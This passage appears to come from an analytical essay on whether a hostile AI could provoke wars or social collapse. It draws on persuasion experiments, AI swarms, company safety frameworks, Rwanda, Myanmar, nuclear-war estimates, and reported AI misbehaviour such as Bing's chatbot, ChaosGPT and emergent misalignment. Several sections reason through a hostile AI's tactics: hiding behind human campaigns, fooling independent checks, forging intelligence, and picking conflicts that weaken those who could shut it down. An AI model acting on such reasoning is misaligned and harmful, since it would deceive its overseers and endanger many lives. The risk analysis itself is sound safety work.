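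Many conspiracy theories accuse a group of secretly harming everyone else, so reducing belief in these theories may remove a reason for hatred. The experiments measured belief but not feelings towards the accused. Costello and colleagues later told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them, so the same ability can reduce conflict or increase it, depending on the instructions.

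AI can also mediate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine and described it in Science in 2024. In small groups, British participants each wrote down their views on a divisive question. The system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

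This experiment comes closer to measuring division than the work on conspiracy theories does, but its participants had agreed to deliberate and had no reason to suspect the mediator. Angry people may not agree to mediation. And if people come to rely on an AI mediator, a hostile one would be well placed to mislead both sides, much as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.

Changing a feed requires less cooperation. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposed turning social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into goals for the programs that rank posts. Piccardi's team built such a feed without help from X, but only for people who agreed to install it. Changing the feed for everyone else would require a decision by X.

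### The warning about swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* that influence campaigns were about to become much more capable. They included Bostrom, and Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who had both worked on the 2025 persuasion experiments. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

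Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated themselves, so software could catch them fairly easily by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm of AI-run accounts could give each one its own slang, interests and posting hours. An account could join a group of gardeners or veterans, make friends there for a year and only then mention politics. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and keep whichever worked.

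Schroeder and colleagues first describe a false consensus rather than a conflict. Agents in many different communities would express the same view, and people would adopt it because everyone else seemed to hold it. This resembles the single falsehood that misleads all ten actors in the earlier shutdown example. A swarm could also give each group a different version of events, so that the groups could no longer agree on anything. And it could drive individual politicians, journalists or scientists out of public life with what looked like spontaneous abuse from thousands of people.

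The sceptics' main argument predates the warning. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because misinformation was never limited by a shortage of falsehoods. The internet already has far more of them than anyone reads, and most people pay them little attention. The 2025 experiments found only a small gain from tailoring messages, which supports their view.

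Hackenburg's team was impressed by AI's skill in argument but also doubts that a lack of such skill is what limits a campaign. A message's reach varies far more than its persuasiveness. Platforms may demand better proof of identity as AI improves, and few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger. The team was less reassured by the idea that people will ignore anything they know an AI wrote, since labeling messages as AI-written hasn't made them less persuasive.

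Schroeder and colleagues answer that the Russian operation of 2016 was limited by the cost and pace of human labour, and that AI removes those limits. This is only partly convincing, because the operation's posts mostly reached a few people who were already strong partisans. Even if AI had produced more posts, they might have gone to the same readers. The swarm's advantage would have to be gaining acceptance in communities that a cruder campaign never entered. That is plausible, and Anthropic's case from 2025 looks like an early attempt, but nobody has yet measured its effect.

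The harms in the warning are conditional. It is harder to test the claim that some attackers may welcome exposure because news of a swarm makes people distrust everything they read. If so, a campaign would do damage even if it failed.

A hostile AI would have much less reason to welcome exposure, because it may lose everything if caught, while a government caught running fake accounts suffers some embarrassment. As with the earlier campaign of 200 small acts, the risk grows with scale. If each of 1,000 accounts has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The AI could lower that risk by working through an existing human campaign, which would take the blame.

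### From one conversation to a patient campaign

Most of these experiments measured people minutes or days after a single treatment. A patient AI would care whether the effects lasted for months, and some of the researchers measured people again months later to check.

| What the AI changed | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, 2025 experiments | Full effect | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
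| Opinions, 2026 experiments | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Opinions, human persuaders in 2026 | 7.3 points | None detectable after 5 to 10 months |
| Donations, 2026 | 21 pence | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

A single conversation therefore leaves a small mark that fades slowly. It matters far more what happens when the treatment continues. Suppose that every week of hostile posts makes people *e* degrees colder, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives into the next week. The total then settles at

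**e / (1 − r)**

At Piccardi's 2.48 degrees a week, the total would be about 5 degrees if half of the effect survived each week, and about 25 if nine tenths did. A shift of 5 degrees would hardly change a country, but 25 might. Piccardi's team surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so it has no estimate of *r*. The formula also assumes that the fiftieth week works as well as the first. Later weeks may have less effect, because people get bored and some of those most open to hostility will already be hostile.

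Short experiments probably understate what a patient campaign could do, because their participants heard from strangers. Messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already has a relationship with. An AI could spend months becoming a person's friend, as Sable does with lonely users in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. It could also surround someone with several apparent friends who agreed with one another, whereas each participant in the opinion experiments talked to a single chatbot.

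But the experiments also gave the AI advantages it would lack in the real world. Researchers paid people for their attention, and nobody argued the other side. If a campaign got 2% of a country's people to have a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the national average would move by about a quarter of a point. Meanwhile, political parties, newspapers and relatives would be pushing people in other directions, perhaps with AI of their own.

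A patient AI could become more persuasive with practice, though perhaps not by much. Hackenburg's team trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind the most. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models and only about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. A swarm would have more data and could also test things other than wording, such as which friend should raise a subject and when. Still, this first attempt at automatic improvement showed no sign of runaway gains.

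The evidence is least informative about small groups of powerful people. Averages over thousands of volunteers matter if the AI wants to divide a nation, but in the earlier example of ten actors, it only had to make a few of them waver. Officials have advisers and access to secret information, which might make them harder to fool, but some of them also use AI every day, so it would already have their attention.

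### How OpenAI and Google treat manipulation

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. It then removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead handle the risk by writing rules for how its models behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as a decision that mass manipulation and disinformation were no longer a critical risk.

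OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and defines it to include influence operations, interference in elections and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets out levels of ability and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

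OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would also revise its Preparedness Framework. The changes it described concern the monitoring, alignment and security of its models, but not persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction that September by adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company took precautions. The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this level but still labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely.

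If a model reached that level, Google would have to show that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable before releasing it. The framework recommends only moderately strict security against theft, partly because manipulation does damage slowly, which gives society time to defend itself. This is reasonable if people notice the manipulation. But an AI trying to divide people would depend on their not noticing, and slow damage is easy to mistake for ordinary politics.

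| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Names manipulation as a severe risk | Yes | Yes |
| Sets a level of ability that triggers precautions | No | Yes, as an experiment |
| Main safeguard | Monitoring after release | Tests before release, then safeguards and monitoring |

Google's level for manipulation covers people who misuse a model. A separate part of Google's framework covers models that act on their own aims, specifically their ability to understand their situation and get round oversight. OpenAI also treats loss of control as a separate risk. Neither company ignores a hostile AI, but an evaluator could test a model's persuasiveness assuming a human is directing it, and test its independence without checking how it could affect public opinion.

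Google DeepMind (2026) has begun to measure how readily a model tries to manipulate people, separately from how well it succeeds. Its researchers randomly assign participants to an AI explicitly steered to manipulate them, an AI without that steering or no AI, then compare changes in attitudes and behaviour. A model that manipulated people without explicit steering would be a warning sign, and monitoring users' instructions could miss it. OpenAI's monitoring also can't cover a stolen copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, because the company can watch only the accounts on its own service.

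## Whether provoked conflict could damage civilisation as a whole

Even an AI that nobody monitored and that persuaded people easily could fail to damage civilisation as a whole by dividing people, because hostility usually doesn't escalate that far. People who despise the opposing political party mostly keep working alongside its members, and most civil wars leave a government in place. To succeed, the AI would have to push people through several stages of worsening conflict, or skip most of them by starting a war between nuclear-armed states.

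### From hostility to state collapse

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted violence between neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa from independence to 1979. In an average year, only about 5 in every 10,000 pairs of neighbouring groups had a recorded violent conflict, although many more had reasons to quarrel.

In democracies, polarisation damages institutions more often than it kills people. Jennifer McCoy and Benjamin Press of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy became severely polarised. In half of them, the country's democracy rating later fell. Dislike of the other party may also have less to do with violence than it seems to. In experiments on more than 8,000 Americans, Jan Voelkel and colleagues made people feel warmer towards the other party, but this did not reliably reduce their support for political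 violence. If the same holds in reverse, an AI could make people colder towards each other without making them much more violent.

Fearon and Laitin studied 161 countries and counted about 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 that each killed at least 1,000 people. The chance of a civil war starting in a given country was just under 2% per year. Once they accounted for income, countries with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have a civil war. Poverty and weak government mattered more, because they make it easier for a small band of rebels to survive.

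Complete state collapse is rarer. The State Failure Task Force, a research group funded by the American government, found fewer than 20 cases between 1955 and 1998 in which central authority broke down for several years. Even if civil wars caused all of them, at most about one civil war in six led to such a collapse.

| Step | How often it happened | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring ethnic groups come to violence | About 0.05% of pairs a year | Africa, independence to 1979 |
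| A country starts a civil war | Just under 2% a year | 161 countries, 1945–1999 |
| A civil war ends in state collapse | At most about one in six | World, 1955–1998 |
| An armed dispute between states becomes a war | About one in twenty | World, since 1816 |

These rates are averages, and an AI could choose where to interfere. If ten fragile countries each have an independent 10% chance of civil war this year, the chance of at least one war is already 65%. An AI that doubled the risk in each country would raise it to 89%, which might be enough for an AI that wanted to cause any deaths at all.

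A power-seeking AI has a harder task, because it needs to weaken the countries that could shut it down. Those are mostly rich countries with strong governments, where civil war is least likely. The countries that are easiest to push into civil war tend to have few data centres and to play little part in a coordinated response to the AI.

### What the worst conflicts did to populations

The share of people killed shows how much loss a society can survive. All of these figures are rough, and some are seriously disputed.

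| Conflict | Deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay's war against its neighbours, 1864–1870 | Disputed | From about 9% to 69% of Paraguayans |
| Taiping civil war in China, 1850–1864 | 20 to 30 million | About 5% to 7% of the Chinese |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | 1.5 to 2 million | About 20% to 25% of Cambodians |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 0.5 to 1 million | About 7% to 14% of Rwandans |
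| Second World War | 70 to 85 million | About 3% to 4% of the world |

A conflict can kill a fifth of a country's people, but no conflict has killed a comparable share of the world's population. The Second World War killed more people than any other war, yet the world's population was still larger in 1950 than in 1940. Paraguay, Cambodia and Rwanda all still exist as states, partly because the outside world was intact.

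Most of these conflicts also had powerful human organisers. In Rwanda and Cambodia, national leaders directed the killing. An AI trying to cause something similar would have to take control of a government or win over its leaders, which is a much larger task than making citizens angry.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda provides the best evidence on whether deliberate incitement can increase killing. In April 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government after the president's assassination and began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station with close ties to the extremists, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and told listeners to kill them.

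In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much of the violence in Rwanda RTLM caused. Hills block radio signals, so one village could hear the station while a similar one nearby could not, for reasons that arguably had nothing to do with how the villagers felt about Tutsis. He calculated each village's reception from the transmitters and the terrain, then compared it with the number of people prosecuted for violence there. In total, about 77,000 people were prosecuted for organised militia violence and 432,000 for individual attacks.

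Villages with one standard deviation more RTLM coverage had 12% to 13% more participants in the genocide. A second station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so the increase apparently came from what RTLM broadcast rather than from radio reception itself. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total.

Much of RTLM's effect was on people who couldn't hear the station. Its broadcasts added about 6,000 militia members in the villages with reception, and the influence of those villages on their neighbours added another 16,000. The station seems to have persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person. An AI trying to provoke violence might likewise need to convince only a few organisers.

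But RTLM gave its listeners an assurance that an anonymous account can't give, that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. It also threatened Hutus who refused to take part, and the threat was believable because soldiers and militias were killing Hutus who opposed the genocide. Some listeners may have joined in without hating Tutsis any more than before.

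Gordon Danning, who worked at a free-speech organisation, challenged the estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), arguing that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. About 34% of households owned a radio in 1991, while only about 20% of people had reception by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. Many Rwandans farmed on hillsides, where the signal was better, and others heard the broadcasts second-hand. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

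Danning also tested whether radio reception helped to predict where people took part in the violence. The full statistical model correctly identified which of two randomly chosen villages had more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% without the radio data. He cited a reanalysis by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, which used larger districts and found no significant link between RTLM's coverage and the level of killing.

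The prediction test is weaker than it looks, because a cause of one tenth of the violence would improve a ranking of villages only slightly, and the other variables in the model may already contain some of the same information. Random mistakes about who listened would also normally make the estimated effect too small. Nyseth Brehm's result is a more serious problem, since a strong effect should not vanish with different boundaries. However, larger districts also hide many of the differences that the original study relied on. Danning himself thought RTLM probably had some effect.

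Interviews with perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide suggest that radio had a modest effect. The political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons in 2002. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he reports that about 85% of those who answered a question about radio said it had not led them to take part, and none called it their most important reason. Most had joined after an official, a local leader or a group of violent men approached them in person. The most extreme recorded broadcasts also came after mid-May 1994, when most of the killing was over.

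Perpetrators may lie, or may not know what influenced them. Even so, the 15% who said that radio led them to take part are not far from Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%. The two scholars disagree less about the size of the effect than about what to compare it with. 10% of the killers is an enormous number of people, but the other 90% would have taken part without RTLM.

Incitement can also fail where people don't already share the hatred behind it. Danning describes a study of Nazi radio in which antisemitic propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but reduced them in places without one. In the Spanish conquests, too, the outsiders did well by exploiting old quarrels.

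### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began an attack on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. UN investigators later traced part of the accompanying online hatred to the army. The *2024 April Bulletin* (2024) of the IIMM, the UN's investigative body for crimes in Myanmar, describes a covert network of Facebook pages that systematically spread hate speech during the attack.

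The investigators examined 43 Facebook pages active between July and December 2017. Rohingya Vision reported in *IIMM announces Myanmar military's spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech* that these pages posted more than 10,000 hateful messages. Several pages often posted the same material, sometimes within minutes, according to Dawn (2024). The campaign continued while soldiers burned villages and killed their inhabitants. Facebook has since removed the pages.

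A separate UN fact-finding mission had already called the role of social media in Myanmar "significant" in 2018. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) notes that Facebook was practically the internet for most people there, but also that the mission described decades of discrimination and rising ethnic tension before the violence. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, went further, telling the UN Human Rights Council that social media had played a "determining role", as Time reported.

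The investigators had much better evidence about who ran the pages than about what the pages caused. Myanmar had no equivalent of the hills that blocked radio signals in Rwanda, so nobody can compare deaths in similar villages with and without Facebook. The soldiers who did much of the killing were under orders and may not have needed persuasion from Facebook. The posts could still have contributed to the violence by leading neighbours to join in or the public to accept what the army did.

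Counting hateful posts may be too narrow a measure. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that most studies of Facebook and the Rohingya look only at posts that portray the victims badly, although other content and conduct on the site may also contribute to violence. For example, a post that praises the army or describes a crackdown as legal might make violence easier without mentioning the Rohingya.

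A swarm of AI-run accounts could do the work behind the 43 pages, but it would still have lacked the army.

### From a crisis to a war between great powers

Hostility within countries could take years to do serious damage, and might do it mainly in countries other than those the AI needed to harm. War between great powers would be much faster, and a few leaders can start one even if most citizens don't hate anyone.

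Leaders rarely let international crises grow into wars between great powers. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists about 500 crises since the end of the First World War, and only a small number became such wars. By the usual count, the last was the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought until 1953. States with nuclear weapons have fought each other since then, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999, but they kept the fighting limited.

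Once a large war begins, though, its eventual size is very hard to predict. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied the battle deaths in wars between states since 1823. For wars above about 7,000 deaths, he found that they roughly follow a power law:

**P(war becomes at least k times as deadly) ≈ k⁻⁰·⁵³**

A war that has killed 10,000 soldiers therefore has about a 30% chance of reaching 100,000 deaths, a 9% chance of reaching a million and a 2.6% chance of reaching ten million. There is no typical size at which wars stop. The estimate for the largest wars depends heavily on the two world wars and reflects very little experience of nuclear weapons. Those weapons might make leaders stop sooner, or might make a failure to stop far worse.

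An AI that wants as many deaths as possible would have reason to provoke a conflict even if it probably wouldn't escalate, because a small chance of an enormous war can be worth more to it than a likely small war. An AI that needs its data centres would see the same chance of escalation as a danger.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an AI's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A report circulating in the military claimed the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

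The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Because it looked like any other report, others in the military acted on it. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.

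Officials checked the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's error, and stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin. Nobody boarded the ship, and CNN could not find out what it was really carrying.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. The account comes from four anonymous people, and the Pentagon did not respond to it. Even if the Americans had boarded the ship, China could have responded in many ways short of war, such as protesting, demanding compensation or seizing an American ship. If boarding had a 5% chance of leading to a war, most such mistakes would end in an apology.

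No AI was trying to cause a boarding, and a person chose to trust the chatbot, so the incident is a better example of conflict as a by-product than of a deliberate plan. It does show that a false report in the right format can lead a military to launch aircraft. Schuler notes that the American military has no single standard for checking information that AI produces. A hostile AI in the same position could have written a similar report on purpose, much as the AI in Clymer's story feeds false intelligence to both sides, and investigators might well have called it another error.

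### How people caught an older false alarm

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the plane meant to serve as the president's command post in a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected the missiles and found no sign of an attack. Somebody had accidentally fed data for a training exercise into the live warning system.

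In both 1979 and 2026, the false information looked exactly like the real thing, and forces began to move before anyone noticed the mistake. People caught it each time by checking evidence it had not affected. If two independent checks each catch 90% of false alarms, only one in a hundred gets past both.

That protection depends on the checks being independent. If an AI had written the false report and could also alter the underlying signals, it would have to fool only one set of people once, so two checks might protect little better than one. The risk would then return to about one in ten, or perhaps higher if the officers used the same AI to do the checking.

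We also know about these alarms only because somebody caught them, so we can't tell from the record how close any of them came to starting a war. If each serious false alarm had a 1% chance of starting a war, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of 70 would do so. An AI that could produce false alarms regularly wouldn't need any particular one to succeed, though each attempt would give people another chance to discover the AI.

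### How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other largely because the victim could retaliate. Even if AI never produced a false report, it might weaken that restraint, most directly by making retaliation less certain. For example, it could help one state find the other's submarines and mobile missiles.

Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on how many warheads would survive a surprise attack. If a country has 400 warheads and an attack destroys 90% of them, it has 40 left, which is enough to ruin any enemy. If the attack destroys 99%, it has 4 left, and missile defences might stop some of those. An attacker might be willing to risk retaliation from 4 warheads but not from 40. If the weaker country expected its rival to develop the technology for such an attack, it might strike while it still could, so war could start before anyone had built the technology.

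Rapid progress would also increase secrecy. A state that gained a decisive new weapon might not be able to demonstrate it without giving its rival a chance to copy or counter it, so the rival might go on believing that the two sides were equal. They would then disagree more about their odds of winning, which Goldstein's model treats as a cause of war. A state may also wrongly believe that its rival is about to gain an overwhelming lead.

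Leaders might make more mistakes if the strategic situation changed every few months, because nobody would have much experience of it and people under stress tend to decide badly. A government that felt threatened by the pace of change might also fall back on national pride, which would make it harder to accept a deal that gave up any independence. Advice from AI might not help, since language models have sometimes escalated simulated crises.

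AI could also make war less likely by helping governments verify treaties, notice false alarms and find agreements that leave both sides better off. But uncertainty about which effect will be larger is itself a reason for concern. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.5% a year, and AI were equally likely to multiply or divide it by ten, the new risk would be either 5% or 0.05%. The average would be about 2.5%, five times the original risk. The harmful effects may also come earlier, because governments will need time before they trust an AI to check a treaty.

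These problems would arise even without a hostile AI, but a hostile AI could make them worse, for example by discrediting another AI that was helping the two sides verify a treaty.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Estimates of immediate deaths depend mainly on which targets are hit. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO that begins in Europe and ends with attacks on major cities. They estimated 34 million deaths within a few hours.

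The largest estimates of harm are for famine after a nuclear war. In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues calculated what would happen if cities burning in such a war sent soot high into the atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and harvests would fail. Xia's team estimated how many people would have no food two years after the war.

| War in Xia and colleagues' study | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
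|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | About 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 | 127 million | About 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 | 360 million | About 5.3 billion |

By these figures, most victims of a nuclear war would live in countries that took no part in it. That would matter a great deal to a hostile AI, because a nuclear war between just two states could kill people on every continent.

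Scientists disagree most about how much soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled an exchange of 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot would stay too low. Alan Robock, who worked on the famine study, and several colleagues replied that the Los Alamos simulation used an area with too little fuel and did not produce the kind of firestorm that lifts smoke high into the air. The atomic bombings of 1945 don't settle the matter, because there was a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

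The famine figures also assume that international trade in food stops and that people adapt only partly. The death toll could be lower if people ate grain that now feeds animals or planted crops that tolerate cold. It could be higher if hunger led to fighting, which the study leaves out. A war between the United States and Russia could therefore kill anywhere from tens of millions of people to more than half of humanity.

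### Disaster, collapse and extinction

A *recoverable disaster* kills many people but leaves enough states, industry and knowledge for the survivors to rebuild within a few generations. In a *collapse*, states and modern industry break down worldwide for much longer, perhaps permanently. *Extinction* means that nobody survives. A local collapse is different from a global one. Somalia lost its central government in 1991 and had no effective one for many years, but its people could still trade with functioning countries.

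A population can recover from almost any loss short of extinction. If 90% of people died and the survivors' numbers then grew by 1% a year, humanity would return to its earlier size in about 230 years. After the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, Europe's population took roughly two centuries to recover. Industrial recovery is harder to predict because nobody has had to rebuild a chip factory without a functioning world economy to supply it.

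Participants in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute thought nuclear war was much more likely to kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 than to cause extinction, defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Group | Kills more than a tenth of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with a record of accuracy | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |

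Both groups thought the great majority of nuclear catastrophes would leave survivors, by a ratio of about 54 to 1 for the forecasters and 15 to 1 for the experts. No such catastrophe has happened, so these ratios are based on judgement.

Social conflict on its own tends to stop before extinction, because people at war usually want something from the other side, such as land or obedience, and have no reason to kill distant strangers. War also destroys the fuel, food and communications that armies need to keep fighting, let alone to hunt down people on remote islands. Even in Xia's worst case, some places, including Australia and New Zealand, would be better able to feed themselves than others.

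Extinction would require a further step after the war, such as a disease, as in the combinations RAND considered, or an AI that survived and killed the remaining people. Each additional step makes success less likely. If an AI had a 10% chance of starting a full nuclear war, a 50% chance of surviving it and then a 10% chance of finding and killing everyone left, the plan would have a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding.

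An AI that seeks power needs far less than this. A war that killed 3% of humanity, as the Second World War did, might leave governments too weak or distracted for several years to stop an AI from taking control. Humanity could not recover from such a war if the AI then prevented the survivors from rebuilding. The most useful conflict for such an AI might therefore be one that disabled its opponents but spared most of the industry it depended on.

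## What AI systems have said and done when given hostile aims or rivals

Nobody has yet caught an AI system trying to start a riot or a war. The nearest evidence comes from what they have said when asked about their darkest wishes, what they have done under hostile orders, and how they have treated rivals in games. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computer systems. This evidence bears on whether an AI would think of turning people against one another, and whether it would choose to when it had other options.

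### Two cases from 2023

On 14 February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked for two hours with the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. He brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind people hide and repress. The chatbot answered that it probably had nothing to hide, because it was just a "chat mode". Roose asked it to imagine a shadow self anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible.

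In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) published the transcript, in which the chatbot's answers grew more extreme as he pressed it. The chatbot first listed acts such as deleting Bing's files, spreading false information and manipulating users into doing dangerous things. When Roose asked whether its shadow self wanted something darker, it began a list that included making a deadly virus, making people argue until they killed each other, and stealing nuclear codes. Microsoft's safety filter deleted the list, so only Roose's summary of it survives.

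The chatbot listed turning people against one another alongside more direct ways of harming them, but only after Roose had repeatedly asked it for worse ideas. Roose thought his questions might have made unhinged answers more likely, and that the model might have been drawing on science fiction. The chatbot also had no way to do anything it listed.

The chatbot's comments on Roose's marriage are more interesting in one respect, because he hadn't asked for them. It told him that he and his wife didn't love each other, and tried to persuade him to leave her. This was a clumsy attempt to separate two people, and it served no evident plan. Microsoft soon limited users to five questions per conversation, according to BigDATAwire's *Has Microsoft’s New Bing ‘Chat Mode’ Already Gone Off the Rails?* (2023).

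Two months later, a user gave hostile aims to a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model act on a goal by breaking it into steps, searching the web, saving files and calling on other AI agents. The user named it ChaosGPT and set it to run until it succeeded. IFLScience lists its five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.

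ChaosGPT began by searching for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It asked another AI agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was interested only in peace, ChaosGPT tried to deceive it and failed. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT then concluded that it needed more power to get such a weapon, and that manipulating people was the best way to gain that power. It turned to Twitter. When Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) appeared, ChaosGPT had posted two messages and had 19 followers. It later gained more than 7,000 followers but achieved nothing.

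Vice concluded that ChaosGPT saw inciting nuclear war as the easiest way to make humanity extinct. That would show a clear preference for division, but the steps Vice describes don't support its conclusion very well. ChaosGPT looked up a bomb and sought followers, but made no plan to set one country against another. Its interest in manipulation also came from its instructions. Its messages were hardly divisive either. One called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence", which gives every reader the same reason to oppose it.

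The case does show how easily someone can give an AI a hostile aim. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* points out that once AI systems can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask for it. If one user in ten million would give such an order, the chance that at least one of 100 million users will do so is over 99.99%.

### Models that turned hostile in training

A model can also become hostile without anyone asking it to. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025, and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The examples contained nothing about violence or AI ruling people.

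The researchers then asked the model eight questions on other subjects, such as what it wished for and what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

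These rates depend heavily on the questions. On a larger set of questions, the rate for GPT-4o was only 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The rates also depend on the training data. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

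Betley's team also trained one model on safe code and another on the same flawed code in examples where users had explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Neither model turned hostile. The researchers therefore suspect that the original model learned the bad intent its examples seemed to show, as well as the bad code.

The published answers contain plenty of hostility to people but almost nothing about turning them against one another. In the opening examples of the Nature paper, the model writes that AI should enslave humans, suggests that a bored user take expired medicine, and tells a user who has had enough of a husband to consider hiring a hitman. Quanta Magazine quotes a model as saying it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. The advice about the husband comes closest to turning people against one another, but the user had already brought up the quarrel.

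Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked about goals more directly. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or the flawed code, then asked the models what they would do if nobody controlled them. The replies included world domination, creating chaos, spreading misinformation, eliminating human intervention and promoting fascism. None of the replies they chose to publish included setting people against one another as a goal, although misinformation and fascism can both have that effect.

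Vaugrante and colleagues also made the models choose between well-behaved and misaligned options.

| Model | Misaligned option chosen |
|---|---|
| Original models | 2% |
| Trained on flawed code | 23% |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 90% |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 13% |

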